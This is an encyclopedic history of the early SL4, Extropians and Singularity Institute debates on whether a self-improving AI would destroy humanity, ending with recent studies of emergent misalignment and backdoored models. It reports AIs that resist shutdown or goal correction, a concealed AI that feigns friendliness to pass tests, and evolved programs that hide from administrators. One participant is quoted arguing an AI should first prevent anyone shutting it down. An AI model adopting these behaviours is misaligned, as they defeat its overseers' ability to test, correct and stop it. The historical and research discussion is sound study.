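# Early Singularity Institute and SL4 debates on whether a self-improving AI would destroy humanity by default

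## Who was debating, and what they meant by a self-improving AI

Between the late 1990s and about 2010, a small group of programmers, writers and academics argued, mostly by email, about what would happen to people if somebody built an artificial intelligence (AI) that could improve its own design. The debate took place on two mailing lists, Extropians and SL4, and around a small non-profit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. No such AI existed, so the participants could not test their predictions and reasoned instead from evolutionary psychology, software design, economics and a good deal of science fiction. Some expected an enemy like Skynet, the military computer in the *Terminator* films. Some expected a mind so much wiser than ours that it would be kind. Others expected a machine with no feelings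 about people, which would kill them as a side effect of doing something else.

The Singularity Institute, since renamed MIRI, set out in 2000 to build a self-improving AI. It now holds that AI development, if it continues, will by default end in human extinction. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky made that case in a 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### The Extropians list and SL4

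The Extropians were transhumanists who wanted humanity to use technology to overcome the limits of the body, including death. Many were libertarians. Their mailing list opened in 1991, and its members wrote about cryonics, nanotechnology, Mars, morality and politics. The circle included Eric Drexler, whose *Engines of Creation* made nanotechnology famous, the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Yudkowsky was posting to the list by 1998, when he was nineteen. The Wikipedia article *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* describes him as "mostly self-educated".

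Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, praised the Extropians at their best as very intelligent people "throwing off sparkles of concentrated future shock". He also relayed three complaints: too little talk about what to do now, too few members with the resources to do it, and too many bad posts. His remedy was a new list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible. The Singularity is the point at which minds smarter than human ones take over the work of invention. He vetted every applicant, but wrote that brains were in oversupply compared with money, so he would relax the standards for any millionaire who "might" be interested. The rules also excluded philosophy, ethics and the question of whether a given future was desirable, which left almost no place for arguments about whether a superintelligence would treat people well. Yudkowsky sent anyone who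 wanted to discuss those subjects back to the Extropians.

The debate found a place on the SL4 mailing list, whose first message went out on February 6, 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology. The name is short for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale Yudkowsky had drawn up to rank how advanced a future a person can face calmly. Level zero is for people comfortable with everyday technology. Level one covers the frontier technology that magazines report on, such as virtual reality. Level two adds medical immortality and the exploration of other planets, and level three adds nanotechnology, human-level AI and the copying of minds into computers. Level four is the Singularity itself, with minds far beyond ours and an end to life as anyone now knows it.

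The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology non-profit, told readers in *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels* that they had probably found their level when the lower ones bored them and the higher ones looked flaky. Yudkowsky complained in an October 2000 message to the Extropians list that most people used the scale to describe what fascinated them, when he had meant it to measure what no longer shocked them. By that standard he put New Agers at about minus three, since pyramids could still impress them. People who joined a list called SL4 had usually already accepted that superintelligence was possible, so they were left to argue about how it would behave.

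SL4 has no clear closing date. One early subscriber recalls in the memoir *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that traffic declined after a couple of years as members moved to live chat. Discussion later shifted to the websites Overcoming Bias, which Hanson started in 2006, and LessWrong. In 2011 a member called SL4 long defunct and proposed formally shutting it down, but the proposal drew only a muted response.

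### The Institute and the regular participants

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) listed the technologies and resources he thought it would take to reach the Singularity and proposed an organization to do the work. The plan involved starting an AI industry and developing open-source software. On July 27, 2000, he founded the Singularity Institute with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins, who funded it. A later note on the plan marked much of it obsolete. The Institute no longer intended to work open-source, and it thought an industry might be unnecessary.

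Until 2006, the Singularity Institute's tax filings gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2001 the Institute began work on Flare, a programming language for writing such an AI, but canceled it in 2003. The capital letter in "Friendly" marks a technical term. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) was the Institute's first long treatment of how an AI's goals could go right or wrong. It defined a Friendly AI as one that acts to benefit people and does not harm them, whatever goes on inside it. "UnFriendly" covers every other AI, including one with no ill will toward anyone.

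Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Institute and wrote most of the texts. Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, funded the Institute and defended its position on the lists. In 2001 Ben Goertzel was chief technology officer of Webmind, a company developing AI, and he wrote a glowing endorsement for the front of *Creating Friendly AI*. He later co-edited the collection for which Yudkowsky (2002) wrote *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. In 2010 he published "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)", the best-known attack on the Institute's view from inside the circle.

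Bill Hibbard worked at the University of Wisconsin's Space Science and Engineering Center and set out his own design for a safe superintelligence in a 2002 book. Eugen Leitl (often "Eugene" in the archive) was an Extropians regular who thought people might well not survive the Singularity. Samantha Atkins, a software developer, posted frequently on both lists. Hanson became the chief critic of the idea that one AI could race ahead of everyone else, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects his 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky on that point.

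### The written record

The Extropians archive is the fullest source. Early subscribers had agreed to keep their messages private, but the surviving copy runs from 1996 and holds about 130,000 messages by about 2,000 authors. A recent searchable version sorts them by author, thread and topic. It also includes the successor list, which brings the total to about 256,000 messages over twenty years. SL4's messages are harder to recover. Copies of some survive on Hibbard's website and in the Extropians archive, but Hibbard's selection will favor the threads he took part in.

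Messages like these show what a named person argued on a given day, but not how many members agreed. Most people on a mailing list read without writing, and frequent posters fill more of the archive than occasional ones. The Singularitarian charter provided for polls and required 80 percent support before anyone could speak for "Singularitarians", but under the same charter members were to keep posts semi-confidential.

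Later accounts need more care. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* describes the safety of AI "by default" as an important topic on SL4, with Yudkowsky on the side of danger, though its author is unsure who was on the list. The memoir also omits that Yudkowsky reached that position only during those years, after first believing something close to the opposite. Dates can be wrong too. The MIRI timeline says the Singularitarian list started on March 11, 1999, as does the list's charter, but Yudkowsky announced on April 5 that it would launch on April 11. The charter calls the launch day a Sunday, which fits April 11 but not March 11.

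The main texts are these. Most of the dates come from the MIRI timeline and a companion wiki, the *Timeline of AI safety*.

| Date | Author | Text | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1996 | Yudkowsky | *Staring into the Singularity* | Machines that speed up their own development |
| January 2000 | Yudkowsky | *The Plan to Singularity* | An institution to bring the Singularity about |
| June 2001 | Yudkowsky | *Creating Friendly AI* | How to design an AI's goals |
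| October 2002 | Hibbard | *Super-Intelligent Machines* | Machines that value human happiness |
| 2003 | Bostrom | "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" | An AI that makes paperclips out of everything |
| May 2004 | Yudkowsky | *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* | Taking an AI's goals from what people would want on reflection |
| 2008 | Steve Omohundro | "The Basic AI Drives" | Why very different AIs would all protect themselves and gather resources |
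| 2008 | Yudkowsky | "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" | The Institute's case for an academic audience |
| November–December 2008 | Hanson and Yudkowsky | *The AI-Foom Debate* | Whether one AI could outrun the world |
| October 2010 | Goertzel | "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea" | A rejection of disaster as the expected result |

### Good, Vinge and the seed AI

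The idea of a self-improving AI is older than the lists. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could build a smarter successor, which could build a smarter one still, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The debate on the lists was largely about that condition. Decades later, Yudkowsky wrote in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that very little work had tried to treat the explosion formally.

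Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction novelist, gave the idea its popular name in 1993 in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He described writers like himself running into "an opaque wall across the future" because an author can't work out what happens in a story once it includes something smarter than the author. The Extropians discussed his essay for two weeks in September 1998, and Vinge joined in. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) began with whether people could understand posthumans at all. If people could not, any confident forecast of a superintelligence's behavior, friendly or grim, was doubtful.

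Yudkowsky's 1996 essay added a calculation that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had made in an earlier form in 1985. Suppose engineers need two years of work to double the speed of computers. Once the engineers are programs running on those computers, each doubling halves the calendar time needed for the next. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … converges to four, so speed would in theory become infinite four years after machines reach human level. This result holds only if every doubling takes the same amount of thought and nothing else causes delay, such as manufacturing the chips. The calculation also concerns only speed, whereas Good's argument was about machines becoming smarter.

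By 2001 the machine at the center of the argument was called a seed AI. Yudkowsky defined it as an AI designed to understand and improve itself, with each improvement helping it to find the next. His nearest real example was Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat built from heuristics, or rules of thumb, some of which rewrote other heuristics. One changed the rule "investigate extreme cases" to "investigate cases close to extremes". Many rewrites produced code that crashed, and Eurisko discarded those and continued. It had no general intelligence and could not program itself to work in a new field. In *Singularity Analysis*, an early essay, Yudkowsky guessed that this would be the last bottleneck in a seed AI's progress, and said that it was only a guess. He acknowledged that progress might stall, quite possibly at the human level.

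How fast an AI would reach superintelligence was a separate question. In *Creating Friendly AI*, a "hard takeoff" carries a mind from roughly human ability or below to superintelligence in days or hours, though one of its tables allows weeks. A slow or "soft" takeoff lasts months or years, during which the AI has to live within the human economy. A program that needed a new generation of chips from a commercial factory for every advance would be a soft case, since its owners could watch each step and stop paying. Yudkowsky (1999) described a hard takeoff in *Re: Singularity?*, replying to Leitl, who had warned of a sea of turmoil. Given a worldwide computer network, some freely available seed AI code and a nanotechnology laboratory with poor security, he wrote, it would all be over "before anyone has time to panic", though he added, "Or at least that's the idea."

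### Supergoals and subgoals

The participants used "goal" to mean what such a machine would be trying to do, without implying that it had feelings. Yudkowsky's first example of a goal was a thermostat's, which turns on the heat at 72 degrees and the air conditioning at 74 and so steers a room toward 73.

A more capable system has a supergoal, an outcome it pursues for its own sake, and subgoals, which it pursues only because it predicts that they lead to the supergoal. Yudkowsky's scheme gives the supergoal a number called desirability, which passes back along these predictions to the subgoals. If the system predicts that C will lead to B, and B to supergoal A, then C usually inherits desirability from A. The system totals the desirability of each option and chooses the option with the highest total, so it acts if acting scores 23.75 and not acting scores 8.94.

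He illustrated the difference with an imaginary planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both have the supergoal of reducing deaths. The Dexters' subgoal of driving on the right rests on a factual belief that accident statistics could disprove. A Friendly traffic computer would check the statistics and switch sides if they favored the other one. It would drop any subgoal that stopped serving the supergoal. By the same logic, an AI could choose an action that harms people whenever nothing in its supergoal counts against the harm.

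### Skynet and the four answers

Almost everyone on the lists knew the story of Skynet, the network of defense computers that turns on its makers in *The Terminator* (1984). Skynet reaches a new order of intelligence, decides that all people are a threat and starts a nuclear war. It then hunts the survivors and sends a killing machine back in time to murder their leader's mother before he is born. In *Terminator 2* (1991), we learn that the war began after the American military gave Skynet control of its nuclear weapons. Skynet learned at an accelerating rate and became self-aware, and its operators panicked and tried to switch it off. It then launched missiles at Russia so that the Russian counterstrike would kill its enemies at home.

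*Creating Friendly AI* treats Skynet as obviously unFriendly. Whether Skynet is hostile is less obvious, because in the second Terminator film it attacks only after people try to shut it down. The debate produced four answers to the question of whether a self-improving AI would destroy humanity by default, and they are easiest to distinguish by the place each gives people among the AI's goals.

A hostile AI aims to harm people, out of hatred, revenge or a wish to dominate. Yudkowsky took his example from folklore. A resentful spirit must obey its master's words, so it picks the cruelest interpretation and turns a man who asks for renewed youth into an infant. He thought readers could learn more about human instincts than about machines from such stories.

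A benevolent AI has people's good among its aims and understands that good well enough to bring it about. Some participants thought great intelligence would be enough to make a machine benevolent, while others thought designers would have to build benevolence in deliberately. Yudkowsky briefly described the good to be done as the elimination of "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity".

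An indifferent AI has no goal of either helping or harming people. The standard example was a machine asked to settle the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The machine converts the whole solar system, including people, into computer hardware because more computing power would help. Yudkowsky recalled first hearing a version of this example from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research.

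The remaining possibility is a misdefined goal, one that somebody meant to benefit people but that harms them when a powerful machine pursues it literally. The classic version is Jack Williamson's 1947 story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots ordered to serve people and guard them from harm take over every part of human life and lobotomize anyone who resists. This case is hard to separate from indifference. Yudkowsky put the Riemann machine in several categories, including that of an order a servant follows too literally. The difference is that Williamson's engineer had tried to put human welfare into the instructions, while the mathematician who gave the Riemann machine its order was thinking only of a proof.

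## The Skynet scenario and what it takes for a machine to be hostile

Yudkowsky spent about thirty pages of *Creating Friendly AI* on the hostile machine that readers knew from films. He wanted to show that hatred, revenge and the wish to dominate are peculiar to evolved animals, and that an AI would not develop them just by becoming intelligent.

One test of whether a machine is hostile is whether it would still harm people if it had everything else it wanted. A machine that kills people for their land has no reason to continue once it has the land, but one that wants revenge will carry on because it wants its victims to suffer.

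The test is inconclusive for Skynet, because a machine might resist being switched off as a means to almost any goal. But "Skynet" was shorthand for the simpler idea of a computer that becomes self-aware, sees people as its enemies and sets out to destroy them.

### Hostile and uncontrollable

A hostile AI is easily confused with one that nobody can control. In January 2001, during a discussion on the Extropians list about taxing AIs, Leitl described how a machine far more intelligent than people would see the tax collectors. They would be dumb "protohominids" threatening to shut it down unless it handed over some of its output. In its place, he would first make sure that nobody could shut him down, then ignore the collectors at best and "nuke the annoying critters" at worst. He concluded that an AI people could control would be good for little more than sorting trash, tidying the house and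 driving a car, and that any useful AI would be uncontrollable.

Yudkowsky replied on January 24 that "uncontrollable" and "friendly" are independent. Martin Luther King and Gandhi were neither docile nor controllable, he wrote, but they were altruistic. He accepted that someone could still argue that a smart AI must be both uncontrollable and unFriendly, and asked only that list members not conflate the two ideas.

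A perfectly obedient machine can also do harm, if its owner orders it to. Goertzel told SL4 in October 2000 that he had no big concerns about an AI becoming evil through its own motives, but did worry about evil people using AI. So even a proof that nobody could control a superintelligence would not settle whether it would want to hurt anyone.

### Why human malice would not appear by itself

Yudkowsky argued that the human traits behind hostility are complex adaptations, meaning machinery with many working parts that natural selection assembled because it helped our ancestors reproduce. He also argued that such machinery does not appear in a computer program unless something puts it there, and compared expecting otherwise to expecting pizzas to grow on palm trees. If both claims are true, an AI will not come to hate or resent people merely by becoming clever.

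Retaliation was his main example of such an adaptation. When a man is punched in the nose, his adrenaline rises and his hands form fists before he has thought about it. The reflex has built-in limits, so he is more likely to throw a punch than to fire a gun. Hitting back helped our ancestors because people are less likely to attack someone who does it. Genes can't store that explanation, so they build the reflex instead. Neurons are also slow, at about 200 ticks a second, so a person who had to reason it all out would react too late.

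Yudkowsky explained selfishness in a similar way. Natural selection works mainly on individuals, so every human instinct centers on the person who has it. He thought the absence of this self-centeredness was perhaps the most fundamental difference between a Friendly AI and a human. In his view, a young Friendly AI asked about its own welfare would answer, "The welfare of what?" Designers would not have to suppress an AI's selfishness, because evolution added selfishness to minds and an AI would never have had it.

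Some people objected that any intelligent being must seek its own pleasure and avoid its own pain. Yudkowsky replied that reasoning can serve the same purpose as pain. An AI with a broken toe could work out that putting weight on it would worsen the fracture and make it harder to cross rooms. It would then protect the toe to achieve whatever goals required crossing rooms.

Yudkowsky traced rebellion to tribal politics. For millions of years, status in the group affected who got food and mates, so people evolved to notice exploitation, resent low status and replace the chief when they could. They also evolved to deceive themselves about their motives. Yudkowsky illustrated this with four equally able candidates for chief. The first admits to wanting the perks and gets no support. The second promises to do as well as anyone else, which impresses nobody. The third falsely claims to be better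 than the others and risks exposure, since people are good at detecting lies. The fourth wins because he sincerely but wrongly believes that he would do far better than his rivals. Selection therefore favors people who honestly think they are seeking power for everyone's benefit.

He wrote that an AI without that history is as likely to slant its beliefs in favor of a tadpole in some puddle as in favor of itself. He qualified this slightly, because a malfunction is more likely to make an AI value part of its own workings than a particular tadpole.

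The usual objection was that an AI would notice how useful retaliation is and give itself an instinct for it. Yudkowsky had heard this so often that he wrote out the conversation as a script. He answered that a processor running at two billion ticks a second can work out almost instantly, each time, why retaliating would help. A built-in instinct might save between 0.01 and 1 percent of the time, but it would sometimes make the AI retaliate when doing so damaged its real goals. By the standard of those goals, the instinct would be a net loss. Retaliation would therefore remain a subgoal, which the AI would drop whenever it stopped being useful.

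Under this answer, people are only as safe as the supergoal makes them. An AI whose supergoal gave people no weight would also keep retaliation as a subgoal, and would retaliate against them whenever doing so served its supergoal.

Others drew the more hopeful lesson from human revenge that people should treat AIs well so that the AIs would reciprocate. Yudkowsky replied that any intelligent machine, even one that wants to build a 200-foot cheesecake or exterminate humanity, will cooperate with rough equals because they can help or hurt it. Once it is much stronger than they are, it no longer has that reason to cooperate. People often stay loyal to friends who are no longer useful, but that loyalty is another evolved instinct, which programmers would have to give an AI deliberately. He saw no reason why friendship conditional on good treatment would be easier to program than unconditional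 friendship.

### The punch in the nose

To show how much instinct does for us, Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine walking up to a young AI and punching it in the nose. Before it hit back for the reasons a person might have, it would have to draw a series of conclusions:

1. *The punch may happen again.* An AI with no social concepts observes that a fist has hit its nose and decides not to stand there next time.
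2. *The punch was deliberate.* The AI has to work out that the attacker wanted to damage it and threw the punch for that purpose. Standing somewhere else now looks useless, because the fist would follow.
3. *The punch served no good purpose.* The AI might ask whether the blow was necessary, and whether it should be punching itself in the nose every so often. Once a programmer had explained, it might politely ask the attacker to stop valuing punches.
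4. *The target was the AI itself.* Here Yudkowsky switched to a program that controls a city's traffic and needs 512 gigabytes of memory. A technophobe removes one gigabyte. The program can tell that it will now model traffic less well, but it has no obvious reason to conclude that the man hates *it*, as opposed to its memory chips or the city's traffic.
5. *The attacker is an opponent.* The program may know from chess that one player's gain can be the other's loss. It still has to realize that the technophobe and itself stand in that relation.
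6. *Hitting back would change his behavior.* Game theorists know a successful strategy called Tit for Tat, in which a player cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. It succeeds only if some of the other players take their opponents' behavior into account, so the AI must also learn that people do this.
7. *Hitting back is worth the trouble.* Onlookers who would forgive a man for returning a punch might call for the destruction of a machine that did so, and the AI might not know about the double standard.

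Yudkowsky thought a Friendly AI would dodge faster or ask its programmers for help. He pictured the programmers waiting until the crowd had seen that the AI was too Friendly to retaliate, and then one of them punching the attacker. He thought that inventing the idea of retaliation would take an AI a great deal of thought, but that AIs would not always be slow to respond, because one that had been through the reasoning once could repeat it in a tenth or a hundredth of a second.

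The example is persuasive for the young AIs Yudkowsky had in mind, which would start with explicit goals and work out the rest, but much less so for mature ones. He expected an AI more intelligent than people to know all about hostility and retaliation already. Such a machine would lack the urge to hit back, but how it used that knowledge would depend on its goals.

### Film clichés and the open door

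Yudkowsky blamed Hollywood for the popular picture of AI and listed its clichés. In films, all AIs understand spoken English, and even one that disastrously misinterprets its orders parses the grammar correctly. AIs don't know what tears or laughter are, and they always ask but never understand the explanation. Yet they have no trouble with subtler feelings, such as the wish to win an argument, and evil AIs make speeches to justify themselves.

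According to the list, film AIs also behave like emotionally repressed people. A good AI that turns evil acquires every negative emotion at once, while an evil one that turns good gradually acquires the full range of human emotions. An AI that shows no reaction to thousands of deaths feels remorse when it kills its creator. Film AIs think at human speed except on stereotypically intellectual tasks, and they give arithmetic results to a few more digits than necessary. Yudkowsky considered two of the clichés fairly realistic: a spaceship's computer would beat the whole crew at chess, and a newborn AI might take over the global computer network in five minutes.

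Most items on the list give a machine a human trait without explaining how it got there. Yudkowsky guaranteed that even an AI trying to exterminate humanity would not make a speech about how people, like the dinosaurs, had become obsolete. He took the threat itself seriously, but thought the films had taught people to worry about "exactly the wrong things".

In *What is Friendly AI?*, a short introduction that KurzweilAI.net published on May 3, 2001, the Singularity Institute argued that an AI has no nature until somebody builds one. In fiction, an AI has an innate nature and its makers impose obedience on it, so the story can begin when the restraints fail. The Institute therefore compared adding more and more restraints against a rebellious nature to charging at full speed into a door that turns out to be open. It also argued that restraints would not save anyone if an AI ever stopped wanting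 to be Friendly.

The Institute thought it was just as wrong to assume good human traits in an AI as bad ones. It gave the example of an AI in a car factory whose absolute supergoal is painting cars green. When the factory decides to switch to red, the AI resists because it predicts that a new goal would lead it to paint cars red, which is bad by its present goal. To the engineers this would look like rebellion, though the AI resents nobody and has no wish to be free. The remedy would be to design the AI from the start to treat its goals as possibly mistaken and open to correction by its programmers.

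Yudkowsky accepted some safeguards. A stray burst of radiation could flip a bit in memory and change an AI's goals, and he thought a Friendly AI would agree that this was worth guarding against and would help. He objected to programmers who thought of themselves as controlling an enemy, and joked that they would lose their "Friendship programmer's license".

His argument leaves a gap, because restraints that fail against a superintelligence, as he assumed they all would, might still work against a weaker machine with badly designed goals. The green-paint AI would resist correction as stubbornly as a resentful one, but the Institute itself remarked that it would have little luck at an infant stage. At that stage, restraints that work against a rebellious AI also work against one that is only mistaken.

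### "The Myth of the Monstrous Machine"

Others rejected the Skynet scenario for reasons that conflicted with Yudkowsky's. In *The Myth of The Monstrous Machine*, posted to the Extropians list on August 23, Molloy (2001) argued that the *Terminator* story ignores how AI would develop. A "virtual zoo" of simpler robots would come first, then many machines like HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and only then a Skynet. People would give each machine access to sensitive systems only as it proved trustworthy, much as they do with human employees, and thousands of experts would test a HAL before it controlled anything dangerous. Molloy added that the general public owned most of the world's computing power, so a hostile machine would face many other machines.

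This plan can fail because a machine can pass tests for the wrong reasons. Molloy wrote that a robot of genius would understand that it had to demonstrate loyalty or its owners would replace it with the next one on the shelf. A hostile robot would understand this as well as a loyal one. Molloy saw this problem and proposed building many intelligent machines so that the others could stop a traitor. That works only if most of them are trustworthy.

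Yudkowsky had described the same problem two months earlier. He wrote in *Creating Friendly AI* that a mature AI whose goals had gone wrong would probably realize it was now at odds with its programmers and pretend to be Friendly until it became superintelligent. He proposed a "flight recorder" that would log every input, so programmers could reconstruct the AI's mind at any past moment and search for when it decided to hide its intentions.

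Molloy's deeper argument was that intelligence and sanity are the same thing. He wrote that the goal of intelligence is to solve problems, so more intelligence means fewer problems, and subversion by a computer would be a minuscule problem, if any, to a superintelligence. He wanted builders to leave values out because he thought they cripple an AI. An AI without them would be "locked onto acquiring true and accurate knowledge" and would outperform AIs that had them. He feared the fallible humans building the AI instead, since nobody would make them pass tests as strict as the AI's.

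In a September thread about a warning by the physicist Stephen Hawking, Russell Blackford asked whether ranking problem-solving above everything else was itself a value judgment. Molloy answered that he was only defining intelligence. But a machine fixed on gathering knowledge has a goal, whatever its builders call it, and that goal includes no requirement to leave people alone. Molloy also wrote that if superintelligence and obstinate humans went to war, he would take the machine's side.

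Yudkowsky and Molloy agreed that a machine would not inherit human malice. Yudkowsky concluded that designers had to give an AI good goals because it would have none of its own, while Molloy concluded that they should give it no values at all. On August 30, the science fiction writer Charlie Stross quoted Lee Corbin as saying that "we ordinarily suppose" non-human AIs won't have interests.

### Breeding an AI by evolution

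If human malice comes from evolution, an AI built by simulated evolution might develop it too. In this method, a computer generates many random programs, tests them, and then mutates and crosses the best ones for many generations. Molloy thought general AI would arrive this way, and he pointed to a system by John Koza whose evolved designs had infringed more than 20 patents.

Leitl (2000) thought so too, and the prospect alarmed him. In September 2000, he told the Extropians that an AI bred this way was extremely unlikely to be friendly, and guessed that Yudkowsky avoided the method for that reason. Molloy suggested using only the friendliest AIs as parents of the next generation. Leitl replied that breeders would not get the chance, because one AI would enter a loop of self-improvement and wipe out all the others. He expected variety to return only afterward, among that AI's descendants.

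The argument became heated in a thread titled "Eugene's nuclear threat". Leitl wrote on October 1 that the proper response to anyone developing a technology that could end the world was a preemptive nuclear strike. It is hard to tell how serious he was. He ranked runaway AI as a greater danger than "grey goo", self-copying nanomachines that consume everything. Yudkowsky objected that this rule would give him the right to kill Leitl on the spot, since Leitl's work might slow AI down in favor of nanotechnology.

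The next day Brian Atkins told Leitl that the Singularity Institute had no plans to use evolutionary programming, so it was the least of his worries. He also forwarded a message in which Goertzel explained to SL4 why he was not afraid of aggressive machines. Goertzel wrote that AIs on the Internet would not grow up among predators and prey. Their "fitness" would depend on how useful they were to people, so they would have no built-in urge to attack.

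Leitl answered that the Internet was already a jungle. Once programs there could improve themselves, their main problem would be system administrators hunting them down and taking away their hardware. Only programs that hid well, schemed well and grabbed processing power would survive. He accepted that the Institute had sworn off evolution but warned that it might return "via the back door" once code was rewriting code.

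An extract from Goertzel's forthcoming book, attached to the same message, gave Leitl some support by describing how competition could change even AIs that people had built to be helpful. Goertzel imagined a community of compassionate AIs that gains one selfish member. The selfish AI has an advantage, others copy it, and the compassionate society falls apart. He suggested that the compassionate AIs could refuse to deal with selfish ones, but admitted that the selfish ones would learn to disguise themselves.

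Leitl's escaped programs would be dangerous, but most of the traits he listed, including stealth, cunning and a drive to acquire hardware, could serve some purpose other than malice. His scenario comes closest to real hostility when administrators try to kill the programs. If people kill a program's relatives generation after generation, selection might eventually favor programs that attack people on sight, much as it gave us the reflex to punch back. Nobody in the thread showed that selection would go that far before the programs became intelligent enough to reason instead.

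Hal Finney, another Extropian, listed four assumptions that had to hold for an evolved AI to end humanity: the method would produce an AI, its self-improvement would not stall, it would want to wipe people out, and it would succeed. He called the third "a leap", since an evolved AI might turn out friendly or might find people useful as tools. He added a fifth assumption, that the outcome would be bad, because replacing humanity with a more aware and curious form of life might not be entirely evil. Samantha Atkins rejected this outright. She wrote that it would be "as bad as it gets" for the dreams of all those generations to end in something that destroyed humanity without transforming it.

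Yudkowsky himself replied to Leitl that nobody had to decide in advance. Before the final step, he wrote, the programmers would have watched the AI's goals at work and seen whether it twisted their suggestions. They would go ahead only if it gave friendly answers in unclear cases and had kept its Friendliness through at least one unaided change in its own philosophy or design. This plan has the same weakness as Molloy's tests, because an AI that was concealing its goals would try to pass.

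*Creating Friendly AI* discusses evolution at length, mainly to argue that a machine evolves whatever traits its contest rewards, which need not be human ones. Suppose programmers mutate copies of an AI and keep the best chess players. Threats to pawns matter in this contest, but nothing threatens the AI's own code except losing. The AI would evolve an instinct to protect pawns but none to protect itself. Any wish to reproduce would disappear, because the AI can reproduce only by winning, and simply wanting to win produces the same moves. To evolve the human habit of self-serving belief, the AIs would need a society with politics and lies, and something like a face that revealed what they believed.

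Yudkowsky also expected evolution to become a poor way to improve AIs as they became more capable. Suppose an AI has 1,000 units of computing power and needs 10 to test one change to itself. It can use 990 units to think up a single good change, use 90 units on each of ten changes, or test a hundred blind mutations. He believed that blind trials would make sense only for very immature AIs.

He still called the method unsafe. A huge run of blind evolution might produce a superintelligence, but it probably would not be Friendly, and he admitted he did not know what it would be. He would try it only as a last resort, if grey goo were already consuming the Earth. A contest in which whole organisms compete to survive does favor selfishness. He worried that builders who believed all altruism was disguised selfishness would find a purely selfish AI easy to evolve, and that evolutionary projects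 might have ten times the funding of their rivals. So he accepted that a machine could acquire something like human selfishness, but denied that it would do so without a process that selected for it.

The dispute continued on SL4, where in January 2004 one member answered the claim that intelligence works much faster than natural selection by pointing out that companies, societies and investment strategies also evolve. The member expected competition for limited resources to keep shaping even minds that designed themselves.

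Philosophers still debate this. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, has argued that natural selection among AI systems will give them instinctive drives to preserve themselves, dominate and accumulate resources. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that this argument is not compelling as it stands, because evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. Yudkowsky's chess players, for example, evolve but do not have to survive as animals do.

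### Learning hostility from human writing

In 2001 Yudkowsky noted that an AI could also pick up human traits by reading. He thought an AI would probably not have to invent retaliation, because it would have read Internet archives containing thousands, if not millions, of hints that people punch back. In a footnote he called it a "genuine possibility" that a fairly stupid AI would retrieve the idea of punching back from human literature. Such an AI would not understand when that response applied, so it might instead try to strangle its attacker, or burst into tears and accuse him of not loving it anymore.

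Today's language models resemble the AI in that footnote more than the blank slate in Yudkowsky's main text. Developers train them to predict enormous quantities of human writing, which includes quarrels, threats and stories about murderous robots. This is consistent with the premise that complex traits need a source, but the source is one Yudkowsky had mostly set aside. A machine can reproduce a human pattern of behavior from its training text without anyone having to evolve or program that pattern.

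A 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues bears on whether hostile talk can appear without anyone teaching it. They fine-tuned language models, training them further on a narrow set of examples in which the model completed programming tasks with insecure code. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), this could make a model broadly misaligned when people asked it open-ended questions about power, harm or social views, an effect called emergent misalignment. It differs from an ordinary jailbreak, in which a user gets a model to drop its refusals, because the altered model may still refuse a direct request for something harmful.

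According to the same summary, other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. It appeared in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma model families. A single rank-1 LoRA adapter, a very small add-on to a model's internal weights, was enough to cause it. Chua and colleagues induced it in reasoning models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches the bad behavior on. Soligo and colleagues have tried to prevent it when fine-tuning on narrow data by penalizing changes in the model's output.

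Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect varies a good deal from one test question to another. Before the narrow training, they recorded the internal activity of models reading the test questions, and from this they could partly predict how well aligned the answers would be afterward. This would make sense if fine-tuning brings out patterns the model had already absorbed from human writing, but a correlation can't establish that, and Zhang and colleagues describe some of their evidence as only "potential signals".

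These results weaken the assurance that a machine will not act like a film villain. A model can produce hostile answers that its trainers did not ask for, so Yudkowsky's guarantee about speeches looks less safe than it did in 2001. But the researchers scored answers to questions, and an answer is weak evidence of a motive. A model that writes about ruling over people may be continuing the sort of text in which a villain speaks. To be hostile, a system would need an aim of harming people that persisted across tasks and guided what it did when it could act. Careless or malicious people write insecure code and give reckless medical advice, so the model may also have learned from its training examples what kind of person to imitate.

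## Whether a superintelligence would be good without being designed to be

A machine without human malice might still do harm, but some people on the lists expected intelligence alone to make a superintelligence kind. They thought nobody would have to program it to care about people, because it would work out for itself that it should.

The best argument that a superintelligence would be good without being designed to be has three premises. First, some moral claims are true for every mind, as arithmetic is. Second, a mind far more intelligent than ours would discover them, just as it would prove theorems we haven't been able to. Third, understanding that an action was wrong would motivate that mind not to do it. Philosophers call the first premise moral realism and the third moral internalism. The argument is appealing because people do sometimes change after thinking. For example, someone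 might stop eating bacon after reading about how farms treat pigs. A machine that could think far more than a person might change in the same way.

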